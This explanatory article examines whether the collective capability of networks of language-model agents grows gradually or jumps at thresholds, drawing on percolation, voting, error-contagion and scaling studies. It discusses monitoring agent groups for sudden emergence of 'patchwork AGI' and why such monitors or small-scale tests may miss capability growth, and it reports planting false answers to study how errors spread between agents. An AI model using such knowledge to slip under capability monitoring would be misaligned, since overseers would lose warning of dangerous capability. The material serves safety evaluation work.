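# Whether the capability of AI agent networks grows smoothly or jumps with size and connectivity

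## What it means for a group's capability to grow smoothly or to jump

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory and can act on a computer system and exchange messages with other agents. Developers often put several agents to work on one problem. The group's collective capability is the success rate or score that its agents reach together on a stated task under a stated budget. It depends on the number of agents, which of them can exchange messages, and the rules by which they pass work to each other. Researchers disagree about whether collective capability rises gradually as a group becomes larger and more densely connected, or stays low for a long while and then changes abruptly.

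### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Whether capability grows smoothly or jumps matters most if general or dangerous capability can first appear in a network of limited agents. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system capable of any task that humans can routinely perform. Its small-scale example is a financial report that none of the agents involved could produce alone. One agent coordinates the work and writes up the result, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trend. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic pressure to favour such networks, because a cheap specialist is often good enough where a frontier model would cost too much.

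*The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, proposes a similar route to AGI through many narrow agents. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) also describes societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model.

Tomašev and colleagues leave open how fast the transition would happen, writing that it "may either be gradual, where skills slowly accumulate, or rapid and sudden". They suggest that a sudden transition could follow the introduction of a smarter orchestration framework, meaning software that is better at dividing up tasks and choosing the right agent and tools for each. They also tie the pace to the cost of deploying agents. If that cost stays high, the network remains sparse and any general capability comes later; if common standards bring it close to zero, the complexity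 of the agent economy could spike. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) describes the hypothesis as one in which general capability may emerge from "a coordination phase transition", which is much more specific than the DeepMind paper's claim. Tomašev and colleagues use "sudden" to mean sudden in time, and a new orchestrator could produce a sudden improvement on the day of its release even if capability responds smoothly to every other change.

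Tomašev and colleagues worry that people may not immediately recognise a patchwork AGI, and they propose monitoring groups of agents for sudden jumps in problem-solving ability. Such monitors may miss capability that grows smoothly, though tests on smaller groups would then give warning of what larger ones will do. If capability has a threshold, even a long record of poor scores offers little reassurance about the next expansion of the network.

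### What experimenters vary and what they measure

Three things can change when a network grows. Network size, N, is the number of agents in the group. Communication degree, d, is the number of other agents with which each agent can exchange information. The coordination protocol is the set of rules for what agents send one another and how they assign work. Their effects are easy to confuse in experiments because, in a group where every agent can reach every other, each new agent also adds links. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 40 agents form 780.

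Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, separated the effect of links from that of size by keeping the group at 40 agents and letting each one exchange results with 0, 8, 16, 24 or 39 others. Their analysis of search tasks shows why the separation is useful: the effects of each depend on the task. When a group tries to guess an unknown password, more agents cover more guesses, but links only prevent duplicated work, because a wrong guess gives no information about the untried ones. When each step reveals the next, as in following a trail of pointers, adding agents or links doesn't reduce the number of steps. Links help most when a result that refutes one agent's idea also rules out ideas that other agents are still pursuing.

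A protocol can improve while N and d stay the same. In Puelma Touzel's theoretical model, agents settle into complementary roles once the loop gain exceeds one. The loop gain is the product of four factors: the persistence of an agent's identity, its cognitive capacity, the fidelity of the channel through which agents read one another's status, and the strength of their shared conventions. Because the factors multiply, an operator who raised the channel's fidelity by 20% would lift a gain of 0.9 to 1.08 and cross the threshold without changing any agent. However, the model describes only the appearance of roles, not whether a group with roles solves more tasks.

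A claim about growth must also specify which outcome is growing. A group may succeed more often at one task, finish the same task sooner, or manage a wider range of tasks. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, let the performance score stand for accuracy, coverage or efficiency, depending on the task. One of these can improve without the others. For example, ten agents that split a pile of independent jobs may finish in a tenth of the time without doing any job better. The patchwork hypothesis is mainly about the range of tasks a group can manage, but a benchmark score usually measures success on one kind of task, so a smooth or jagged benchmark curve is only indirect evidence about the hypothesis.

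### Smooth growth, crossover and phase transition

Growth is smooth when each increase in the input changes the output modestly and no particular input value marks a change in kind. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem independently, and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer. The chance that a group of N agents succeeds is then 1 − 0.95^N, which is 5% for one agent, 40% for 10, 64% for 20 and 87% for 40. Each added agent raises the chance by less than the one before, and there is no sudden jump at any group size.

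A crossover is a fast but smooth change that does not sharpen without limit as the system grows. Suppose every agent in a network needs ten documents to finish a report, and each agent it is linked to has any given document with probability one half. An agent with d links finds all ten with probability (1 − 0.5^d)^10, which is 0.1% for one link, 52% for four and 96% for eight. Anyone who tested only one link and eight links would report a jump. But the formula does not depend on the number of agents, so a network of 5,000 agents follows the same curve as a network of 50.

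A phase transition, such as the freezing of water, is a change in a system's overall state at a critical value of some parameter. The change gets sharper as the system gets larger. Majority voting is a simple example of this sharpening. When agents vote independently on a yes-or-no question, the parameter is each agent's accuracy, and its critical value is 50%. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

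| Agents voting | Each agent 45% accurate | Each agent 50% accurate | Each agent 55% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37% | 50% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 50% | over 99.9% |

The same ten-point improvement in the agents takes a small group from somewhat unreliable to somewhat reliable, and a large group from almost always wrong to almost always right. (Physicists usually keep the term "phase transition" for systems whose parts influence one another, which these voters do not. The example shows only what sharpening looks like.)

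A critical value can also mark the point where a quantity starts to shrink instead of grow, and such a value need not produce a visible jump. Zheng and colleagues track the number of wrong candidates that a searching group is still considering. When wrong candidates far outnumber the checks the group can make in a round, their number is multiplied each round by about b(1 − mq)^d, where b is the number of new candidates that branch from each survivor, m is the number of checks per agent, q is the chance that one reported result eliminates a given wrong candidate, and d is the number of links per agent. If b = 2 and mq = 0.1, the factor is 1.06 with six links per agent and 0.96 with seven, so the critical degree lies between six and seven. After 10 rounds, the number of wrong candidates has risen by 84% with six links and fallen by 36% with seven. After 100 rounds, it is about 445 times the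 starting number with six links and about 1% of it with seven. Zheng and colleagues note that because real searches stop after a limited number of rounds, they show a smooth crossover in success even where the theory gives a critical degree.

### The steepening test

Researchers cannot distinguish a crossover from a phase transition using a single steep curve, so they repeat the experiment at several system sizes and measure the width of the rise each time. If the width keeps shrinking towards zero as the system grows, they have evidence of a phase transition, and if it levels off, they have a crossover.

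Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, applied the test to simulated foragers, which are simple learning programs and not language models. The foragers could see one another but not the targets they were collecting. In groups of 50, foragers with a short visual range were no more efficient than a forager without sight. Beyond a certain range, their efficiency jumped to a higher plateau as they stopped searching alone and began to head for others who had just found something. When the researchers enlarged the system at fixed density, the onset of the transition remained well defined, but its width did not shrink to zero as the number of agents grew. They therefore classify the change as a crossover, although on a graph it looks very much like a phase transition.

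The test can mislead when the sizes are too small. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) revisits a classic model in which agents on a grid move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. Gauvin and colleagues had earlier studied grids up to 60 cells a side and found scaling much like that of the Ising model, the standard physics model of a magnet with a true phase transition. The resemblance disappeared at 160 cells a side. Another apparent sign of criticality held at 40 and 80 cells a side but disappeared at 320, because the transition point changed with size and the comparison had mixed systems on either side of it.

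Researchers have begun to apply the same analysis to groups of language models. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies *collective alignment*, in the sense of agents coming to hold the same position. It measures how the peak in a group's susceptibility (roughly, how strongly its overall state responds to a small push) changes with size. For agents built on the model Llama 3.1 8B, the peak about doubled when the number of agents quadrupled. It would have stayed the same if the agents were independent, and quadrupled if they moved as a single block. So the agents do influence one another, though not over the long distances that a critical system requires. With another model, Phi-4-mini, the scaling came close to the Ising value, which the paper attributes to coincidence over a limited range of sizes. There is even less evidence about capability. Zheng and colleagues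 varied the links but ran their main experiments only with 40 agents, so those experiments can't show whether changes in capability become steeper as groups grow.

### Fixing the model, the task and the token budget

A curve of capability against size or number of links shows the effect of that variable only if everything else stays fixed. If agents are added and the model is upgraded at the same time, nobody can tell which change caused the improvement. The task also has to stay the same, because the same change to a network can help with one task and do nothing for another, as the password and trail-of-pointers examples show.

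The budget is easier to overlook. A group of N agents that talk for T rounds makes roughly NT model calls, where a single agent makes one. Extra calls improve results even without communication, since one can sample several answers and take the most common. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) cites experiments by Choi and colleagues across 14 pairings of models and benchmarks. Average accuracy was 0.670 for a single run and 0.715 for five agents that debated. A plain vote over the independent answers those five agents gave before debating reached 0.747, so sampling and voting alone improved accuracy more than debate did.

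A token-matched comparison deals with this by allowing a single agent to produce as many tokens as the whole group, which separates the effect of organisation from that of extra computation. If every agent reads the others' latest messages in each new round, a debate between N agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as NT + (T − 1)N(N − 1)r independent answers by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With r at one half and two rounds, five agents use as many tokens as 20 independent answers, and ten agents use as many as 65. Doubling the group more than triples the tokens used, so much of the rise in capability with group size may come from extra computation.

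Budgets often can't be matched exactly, because tokens, money, elapsed time and calls to outside tools do not increase in proportion to one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore credits a group with a gain only against a baseline that used at least as much of the resource in question, and rules the gain out if a baseline that used no more did as well. The five-answer vote used no more and did as well, so it rules the gain out. Fan and colleagues divide the group's performance by the best that a single agent achieves on the same budget, and count only values above one as a gain from collaboration. The choice of budget can determine the result. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents match or beat groups on questions that require several linked steps when both have the same number of tokens for reasoning.

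Token-matching helps identify what causes a change in capability. Judging whether a network is dangerous also requires results without token-matching, because a group that reaches a harmful capability only by using more tokens still has that capability.

### Three views

On the threshold view, networks have critical points, below which adding agents or links makes little difference and above which the group behaves differently. Its models draw on percolation, in which scattered clusters suddenly join into one connected network, and on related theories of phase transitions.

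On the gradual view, adding agents and links to a group raises its collective capability in small increments, which shrink until capability levels off. If so, measurements on small groups are a reasonable guide to somewhat larger ones.

On the measurement view, many reported jumps come from how researchers score or plot success, for example with a metric that gives credit only for a completely correct result. This argument was first made about emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones, and its proponents extend it to groups.

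## The case for jumps: thresholds in links and in reliability

The threshold view is older than language models. In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center published "Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems". They predicted that large networks of interacting programs would change behaviour suddenly as connectivity passed a critical value.

### The prediction of 1987

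Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the model behind the prediction. Each process sets off z others on average. The expected number of processes u steps from the start is z^u, and the expected total is 1 + z + z² + …, which equals 1/(1 − z) when z is below 1. The total is 2 when z is 0.5, 10 when z is 0.9 and 100 when z is 0.99. At the critical value, z = 1, it becomes infinite. A real network has a finite number of nodes, so its total levels off near the critical value instead.

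The same arithmetic determines how much work a search takes. Suppose a program looks for the one correct path through a tree with b branches at every fork, using a rule of thumb that removes most wrong branches but lets a share p of them through. Each surviving wrong branch leads to more forks, so z is b times p. With ten branches at each fork, the critical share is 10%. In a tree ten levels deep, the program examines about 24 nodes if 9% of the wrong branches survive and about 39 if 11% do. In a tree 100 levels deep, it examines about 465 nodes at 9% and about 680,000 at 11%. A slightly better rule of thumb can therefore determine whether a large search is feasible, even though it makes little difference to a small one.

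Shrager, Hogg and Huberman (1987), in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*, tested the prediction on a kind of network that psychologists use to model memory. Each node stands for an item, and activity spreads along links between related items. The researchers generated random networks of 100 nodes, kept one node permanently switched on and recorded how many others became active, with 25 trials per experiment. They raised the number of links from 20 to 100, and so the mean from 0.4 links per node to 2. The theory predicts that activity should begin to reach distant nodes at a mean of one. The rise was gradual because the networks were so small, but the relative variation between trials peaked at about 50 links, where the mean is one. Large fluctuations are typical near a phase transition.

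Shrager and colleagues concluded that performance may also change abruptly in systems that add links as they learn. But they measured how far activity spread, and extending their result to capability requires a separate argument.

### When one connected group appears

The simplest such argument starts with agents that acquire links at random. Mathematicians have studied random networks since Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work around 1960. *Network Horizon Dynamics I* (2019) describes a phase transition in which rising connectivity produces a giant connected component, a single connected group that holds a sizeable share of the network.

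Let c be the mean number of links per agent and S the share of agents in the largest connected group. An agent is outside that group only if none of its neighbours is in it. Any other agent is a neighbour with probability c/(N − 1) and is in the largest group with probability S, so it fails to provide a way in with probability 1 − cS/(N − 1). All N − 1 of the others fail to provide one with probability (1 − cS/(N − 1))^(N − 1), which approaches exp(−cS) as the network grows. This is the share of agents outside the group, and therefore

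S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always satisfies the equation. A second solution exists only if c is greater than one. Plotted against S, the left side is a straight line with slope 1, while the right side starts at zero with slope c and then flattens, so it must start out steeper than the line to meet it again. Below one link per agent, the network consists of small clusters, and even the largest holds a negligible share of a large network. Above one, a single group takes in more and more of the agents as c rises.

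Suppose a task needs five specialists, each the only one of its kind in the network, and all five must be in the largest group to work together. If S is the fraction of agents in that group, the chance of success is about S to the fifth power.

| Mean links per agent (c) | Share in the largest group (S) | Chance that all five specialists are in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |
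| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

S is zero up to c = 1 and roughly 2(c − 1) just above it, so the curve has a kink at the threshold but no jump. It is still a true phase transition, because the kink gets sharper as the network grows. With 1,000 times as many agents, the change is blurred over a range of c about ten times narrower.

The chance of success rises even more slowly than S at first, because it is the fifth power of S. At 1.1 links per agent it is about one in 6,000. Tests at 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1.1 links per agent would almost all fail and show no trend to extrapolate, yet doubling the links to 2.2 per agent would raise the chance of success to roughly 40%. This difficulty in predicting later gains from early tests is the threshold view's main warning about evaluation, and it arises even though the curve has no jump.

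The warning depends on the specialists being rare. If the network contains hundreds of agents of each kind, some small cluster will probably include all five kinds well before c reaches one, so the threshold matters little for this task.

### What a common protocol does

Adopting a common protocol can push a network past the threshold in one step. Suppose two equally large populations of agents use incompatible message formats. Each agent has on average 0.8 working links within its own population and 0.8 contacts in the other population that it can't communicate with. Both populations are below the threshold, so neither has a large connected group. A shared format turns the unusable contacts into links, and the two populations become one network with c = 1.6 and S = 0.64. The chance of completing the five-specialist task rises from practically zero to 11%.

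The common standards that Tomašev and colleagues discuss could produce a sudden improvement in this way, without anyone adding an agent, improving a model or making a new contact. The change is sudden in time because the protocol raises c from 0.8 to 1.6 at once. If the populations adopted the format one agent at a time, S would follow the continuous curve.

The result also depends on how many unused contacts the agents had across the divide. With 0.1 per agent, c would rise only to 0.9 and no large group would form. The critical number in this example is 0.2 per agent.

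### Networks that do leap

The largest group can jump in size if agents need more than a single link. For example, each agent might need at least three working partners, perhaps to check its results. If we remove every agent with fewer than three partners, and keep removing any that fall below three as a result, the agents that remain form what network theorists call the 3-core. In a large random network, no 3-core exists until the average number of links per agent, c, reaches about 3.35, and when it appears it already contains about 27% of the agents.

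Interdependent networks behave the same way. Each agent needs a place in the largest group in each of two networks, such as one for messages and one for access to computing power. If both are random networks with the same c, the equation becomes S = (1 − exp(−cS))². S stays at zero until c is about 2.46, then jumps to 0.51. It jumps because failures cascade. An agent that loses its place in one network drops out of the other, which may cut off more agents in both. Even so, the chance that five unique specialists are all in the group jumps only from zero to about 3.5%, then rises continuously.

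In 2009 Dimitris Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer reported that the size of ordinary connected groups could also jump. Their rule draws two possible links at random and keeps the one that would join the smaller groups. This delays the appearance of a large group, which then grows so quickly in simulations that they called the effect "explosive percolation". Two years later, Oliver Riordan and Lutz Warnke proved that rules of this type give a continuous transition, but one so steep that networks of several hundred thousand nodes seem to jump. This is a reason for caution about jumps reported in far smaller groups of language models, such as the MacNet system.

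### Voting and the quality of agents

Reliability also has a threshold, at 50% accuracy for each agent, as in the earlier example of majority voting. The Marquis de Condorcet described it for juries in 1785. Raising each agent's accuracy from 45% to 55% changes a small group's reliability only a little, but it takes the majority in a group of 1,001 from almost always wrong to almost always right.

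Adding voters sharpens the change because the expected lead of correct votes over half grows faster than chance variation. Of 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, about 5 more than half vote correctly on average, but the count typically varies by about 5 either way, so the majority is often wrong. Of 1,001 such voters, about 50 more than half vote correctly on average, and the count typically varies by only about 16. The lead is proportional to the number of voters, and the variation is proportional to its square root. Voting therefore passes the steepening test, since quadrupling the number of voters halves the range of individual accuracy around 50% in which the majority's answer is uncertain.

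Adding voters of the same quality does not produce such a jump. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate exactly how much each added voter raises the network's accuracy. Going from an odd number of voters to the next even number adds nothing, and going from 2r voters to 2r + 1 adds (p − ½) × C(2r, r) × [p(1 − p)]^r, where p is each voter's accuracy and C(2r, r) is the number of ways to choose r voters out of 2r. At 55% accuracy, going from one voter to three adds 2.5 percentage points, and going from 101 to 103 adds about 0.2. A voting network thus improves in small, shrinking steps as it grows, but the larger it is, the more abruptly its accuracy changes when a change of model moves its agents' accuracy across 50%.

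The figure of 50% applies to questions with two possible answers. With more, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. (A group can also pass a threshold in reaching consensus, but agents can agree on a wrong answer as firmly as on a right one.)

### Error correction over a million steps

Long tasks make the reliability threshold much more important, because even a small error rate makes the whole task fail if every step has to be right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but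 failed almost completely with more.

Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate agent, which saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

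and raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of completing the whole task. If agents are right 99.9% of the time, a single answer per move has practically no chance of getting through the puzzle. A required lead of two votes gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The system used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, and completed the puzzle without an error.

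The formula has a strict threshold at p = 0.5. No amount of voting helps if p is at or below it. Above it, a large enough lead always exists, and the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For agents that are right 99.9% of the time, a task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of four votes instead of three. The table applies the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues to the 20-disk puzzle, for a 90% chance of completing it.

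| Accuracy per step | Lead required (votes) | Model calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 403 | about 20,000 |
| 50% or less | no lead is enough | – |

The practical threshold on a fixed budget is therefore higher than 50%. An operator who can afford ten calls per step needs agents that are right about 90% of the time, and one who can afford 200 needs 60% accuracy. As models improve, a fairly small gain in accuracy can make an unaffordable task cheap.

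Meyerson and colleagues call the result a multi-agent advantage, because a single agent could not have solved the puzzle. It is strong evidence that error correction works but weaker evidence about general capability, because the prompt contained the strategy, the division into steps was known in advance, and a short conventional program solves the same puzzle. The method also depends on very small steps. Votes count together only if the answers match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely do, so by their formula agents that took on 10,000 moves at a time would cost several thousand times as much. Meyerson and colleagues consider it an open question whether some important problems cannot be divided this way.

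### How errors spread

Agents that answer separately and then vote can outvote an error, but when agents read one another's work, the error can spread. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent typically accepts flawed input that a human colleague might question, and that every later agent in the chain then builds on the mistake.

Niu and colleagues adapt the mathematics of epidemics to this problem. They follow one false claim through a network in which an agent can hear the claim, adopt it and pass it on, or reject it. The important quantity is R, the average number of agents that one mistaken agent misleads before someone corrects it. When all agents have the same number of links d, R = qτd, where q is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after exposure to it and τ is the amount of exposure that each link carries. If R is below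 one, errors die out, and if it is above one, they multiply. This is the branching model of 1987 again, with R in place of z. (Zheng and colleagues derive their critical number of links in a search from a similar balance.)

Links can therefore both improve and reduce reliability. An agent that takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours needs enough links to be accurate, but each link can also spread errors. Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time and need at least 16 links each to reach 90% by voting. With τ at 0.12, errors die out at any number of links if agents adopt one false claim in six. If they adopt one in three, errors die out only below 25 links per agent, so 16 to 24 links work. If they adopt two in three, the limit falls to 12 links, so a network that worked before would fail, and changing the number of links could not fix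 it.

The upper limit depends on how agents divide their attention. If each sender splits a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, adding links weakens each one, and R no longer depends on the number of links.

The threshold is hard to see in small networks. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations with 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents came to assert the false claim. When agents adopted one claim in three, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 links per agent (R = 0.64) and in 19.6% of runs with 30 links per agent (R = 1.2). The risk quadrupled, but it did not jump suddenly as R passed one.

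They also tested six copies of the model Grok 4.3 and planted a false answer in one of them. With two, four and five links per agent, the planted answer misled on average 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbours in the first round. Each agent saw a stated reliability for its own source and for the false report, and always followed whichever was rated higher, so the design determined in advance that two of the six agents could be persuaded. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents to an error, but it can't show how easily language models mislead one another in ordinary work, and six agents are too few to reveal a threshold.

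### Shared errors

The voting threshold depends on agents making errors independently, but agents that run on the same model often make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, then N agents provide about as much evidence as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. At a correlation of 0.1, a group of 1,001 provides about as much evidence as ten independent agents, and adding more agents cannot raise that number above ten. If each agent is right 55% of the time, the majority is then right about 63% of the time, instead of over 99.9% with independent errors. The range of agent accuracies around 50% where the majority is unreliable therefore stops narrowing as the group grows, which turns the phase transition into a gradual crossover.

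*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports a similar result from a practical system in which three copies of an agent identify hazards and vote. Voting protected the system against the weakest copy but did not clearly improve on the best one.

Defenders of the threshold view can answer that designers can reduce the correlation between errors. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because both suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain, and discarding the suspect answers reduced the number of such moves. The researchers also suggest rewording the prompt between votes and using more varied agents. When they ran a preliminary test of 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times.

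These remedies work for errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model's most common answer at some step is wrong, voting makes the error more likely. One such step is enough to ruin a million-step task, so agents must be right more often than wrong at every step, not just on average. One move in the 20-disk puzzle took 18 rounds of voting to settle, for no apparent reason.

### Dense platforms and designed networks

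The threshold, an average of one link per agent, is so low that many agent systems passed it long ago. On a platform where any agent can message any other, each of 1,000 agents has 999 possible links, and an average of ten would connect more than 99.99% of a random network. Designers also don't add links at random. A single coordinator linked to every agent connects them all with an average of fewer than two links per agent, and each agent added this way enlarges the connected group by exactly one. The percolation threshold therefore probably explains little within one company's system.

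It is more relevant to connections between platforms, where no one designs the whole and where incompatible formats, access rights and payment systems keep agents apart. A bridge between two platforms can matter even if each is far above the threshold. Suppose two equal populations have three links per agent but no links between them, and five unique specialists are scattered over both at random. All five are in the same population one time in 16, so the chance that they can work together is about 5%. If one agent in ten then gets a link to the other side, the chance rises to 76%, because each population already has a large connected group and a few working links are enough to join the two. In this example, measuring how well connected each platform is would not reveal the change.

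### Links that carry no useful work

A path between two agents means only that a message could travel along it. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, language-model agents that were free to choose what to send often didn't report their results, especially negative results that would have saved other agents work. The theory can partly account for this. If only a share f of links carries useful work, the threshold depends on the number of useful links per agent, f times c, and so rises from one link per agent to 1/f. If one link in ten is useful, the threshold is ten links per agent, which makes dense platforms less obviously safe from a threshold effect. Better communication habits could then move a network past the threshold without adding links.

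Long paths are a more serious problem. In a random network, the typical distance between two connected agents is about ln N / ln c, where N is the number of agents and c is the average number of links per agent. For 10,000 agents, that is about 13 links if they average two links each and four if they average ten. If every hand-over succeeds 90% of the time, work arrives intact about 25% of the time over 13 links and 66% over four. Paths are longest just above the threshold, so the newly connected group is least useful when it first appears, and capability rises later and more gradually than connectivity. Error correction can recover part of the loss. With three independent attempts and a majority vote at each hand-over, reliability per link rises from 90% to 97%, and the chance that work arrives intact over 13 links rises from 25% to 69%.

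## The case for gradual growth: measured returns to adding agents

The most direct test of how a group's capability grows is to add agents while holding the model and the task fixed. Researchers who do this mostly report gains that shrink as the group gets larger, and losses on some tasks. On the gradual view, basic probability and the effort of keeping agents informed about one another's work can explain both.

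### Repeated attempts at tasks of varied difficulty

The simplest thing a group can do is attempt the same task many times and have a reliable checker pick out any correct result. The earlier example gave each attempt a 5% chance. With a chance of p, n independent attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt succeeds independently with a small probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 10% after about 0.1/p attempts and 90% after about 2.3/p. Getting from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, whether p is one in a hundred or one in a million. A harder task needs a larger group, but the rise is no steeper relative to group size, so it is a crossover rather than a phase transition.

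The average score on a benchmark of many tasks rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the score on any one task. Suppose the chance of success per attempt ranges across tasks from one in a million to certainty, with as many tasks between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and so on down the scale. The nth attempt at a task helps only if it succeeds after the previous n − 1 have all failed, which has probability p(1 − p)^(n − 1), where p is the chance of success per attempt. Averaged over all the tasks, this is almost exactly 1/(13.8n), where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. The tenth attempt therefore adds a tenth as much as the first, and the average score grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

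| Attempts | Average score, tasks of varied difficulty | Average score, every task at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 21% | 1% |
| 100 | 38% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 71% | over 99.9% |

With varied tasks, going from 10 attempts to 100 adds about 17 points, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000. With equally hard tasks, anyone who stopped at 100 attempts would be surprised by the score at 1,000. The slow and steady growth in the middle column comes from the mix of difficulties, and a different mix would change the curve. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on an ordinary scale, the average score would be n/(n + 1), which is already 91% after ten attempts. Tasks that the model can never solve limit the average, however many attempts it makes.

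### The cost of coordination

Agents that divide up a job can do better than agents that all attempt the same job, but they have to spend time coordinating. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) models this coordination time simply, by assuming that each communication link takes a fraction c of an agent's time. If all n agents talk to one another, each spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination. If they communicate through a reporting tree, where each agent talks only to its manager and its own staff, the average share is 2c(n − 1)/n, which stays below 2c.

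If each link takes 2% of an agent's time, ten agents in a fully connected group do the work of 8.2 agents with no links. Twenty-five do the work of 13, the maximum for such a group. Forty do the work of only 8.8, and 51 spend all their time coordinating. In a tree with the same time per link, coordination never takes more than 4% of an agent's time on average, so useful work keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of agents. The fully connected group's output starts to decline beyond a critical size, but it changes smoothly on both sides of that size.

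Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a language model with 120 billion parameters, to operate as a team. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, each a copy with its own instructions and memory. The agents share files and a message board, and in training they all received the same reward for the team's result. On long tasks, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. That share would have risen to 96% if it had grown as in a fully connected group, and to 21% if it had grown as in a tree, so the teams behaved much more like a tree.

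In the same study, lines of code grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so doubling the specialists produced about a third more code. The number of pairs of agents that exchanged private messages grew in proportion to team size. Public communication grew faster than team size. Reads of the shared archive grew with an exponent of 1.13, and posts to channels and reads of colleagues' working records grew even faster.

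Code grew faster with team size on open-ended tasks, with an exponent of 0.66, than on tasks with a fixed specification, where the exponent was 0.31 and there may be less left for an extra agent to do. Zarov and colleagues warn that these exponents are too low because the team sizes behind them leave out the chief executive. If code grew in proportion to the whole team, their method would still give about 0.73. The figure for open-ended tasks is not far below that, so those teams may have lost little output per agent as they grew. However, lines of code are a crude measure of output, and two to nine agents is a narrow range for estimating an exponent.

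### From one agent to 1,024

The longest measured curve of returns to adding agents comes from *Agensh*, a Microsoft Research paper by Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026). Groups of agents had six hours, without internet access, to rebuild a large program that they could run but whose code they could not read. Hidden tests then compared the behaviour of their version with the original. The study used the five hardest of the 200 programs in a benchmark called ProgramBench, including the video tool FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc.

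Every agent ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and received the same instructions, except for its name. No agent was in charge. Each announced which part of the program it would build, built it, compared the part's behaviour with the original, merged the code into the shared version and picked another part. Agents could message one another, and they kept a shared log of established facts and failed ideas to avoid repeating one another's work.

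| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | – |
| 32 | 26.52% | – |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.06% |

On pandoc, each doubling of the group added about 2.4 points on average up to 128 agents and 1.4 points from there to 1,024. The last 896 agents together raised the score by 4.1 points. These gains are roughly what the gradual view predicts. The average over the five programs fits that prediction less well, because each doubling added about 0.5 points up to eight agents, 2.9 points from eight to 32, and 1.1 points from 32 to 128. With five programs and no error bars, it is unclear whether the faster growth in the middle is a real feature of how such groups work or the result of chance.

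Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour check. Reaching that level took until the 60-minute check with 32 agents and the 90-minute check with eight. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours.

Zhan and colleagues describe how agents worked differently as their groups grew, although nobody had told them how to organise. Groups of eight agreed on interfaces so that members could build matching parts separately. In a group of 32, one agent found a counterexample to work that others had approved, and they withdrew their approval until the author had fixed it. With 128 agents, members began choosing reviewers for their relevant experience, and with 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' code. Yet the five-program average differs by at most 5.8 points between neighbouring sizes, so new forms of organisation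 can appear without a dramatic change in what the group achieves.

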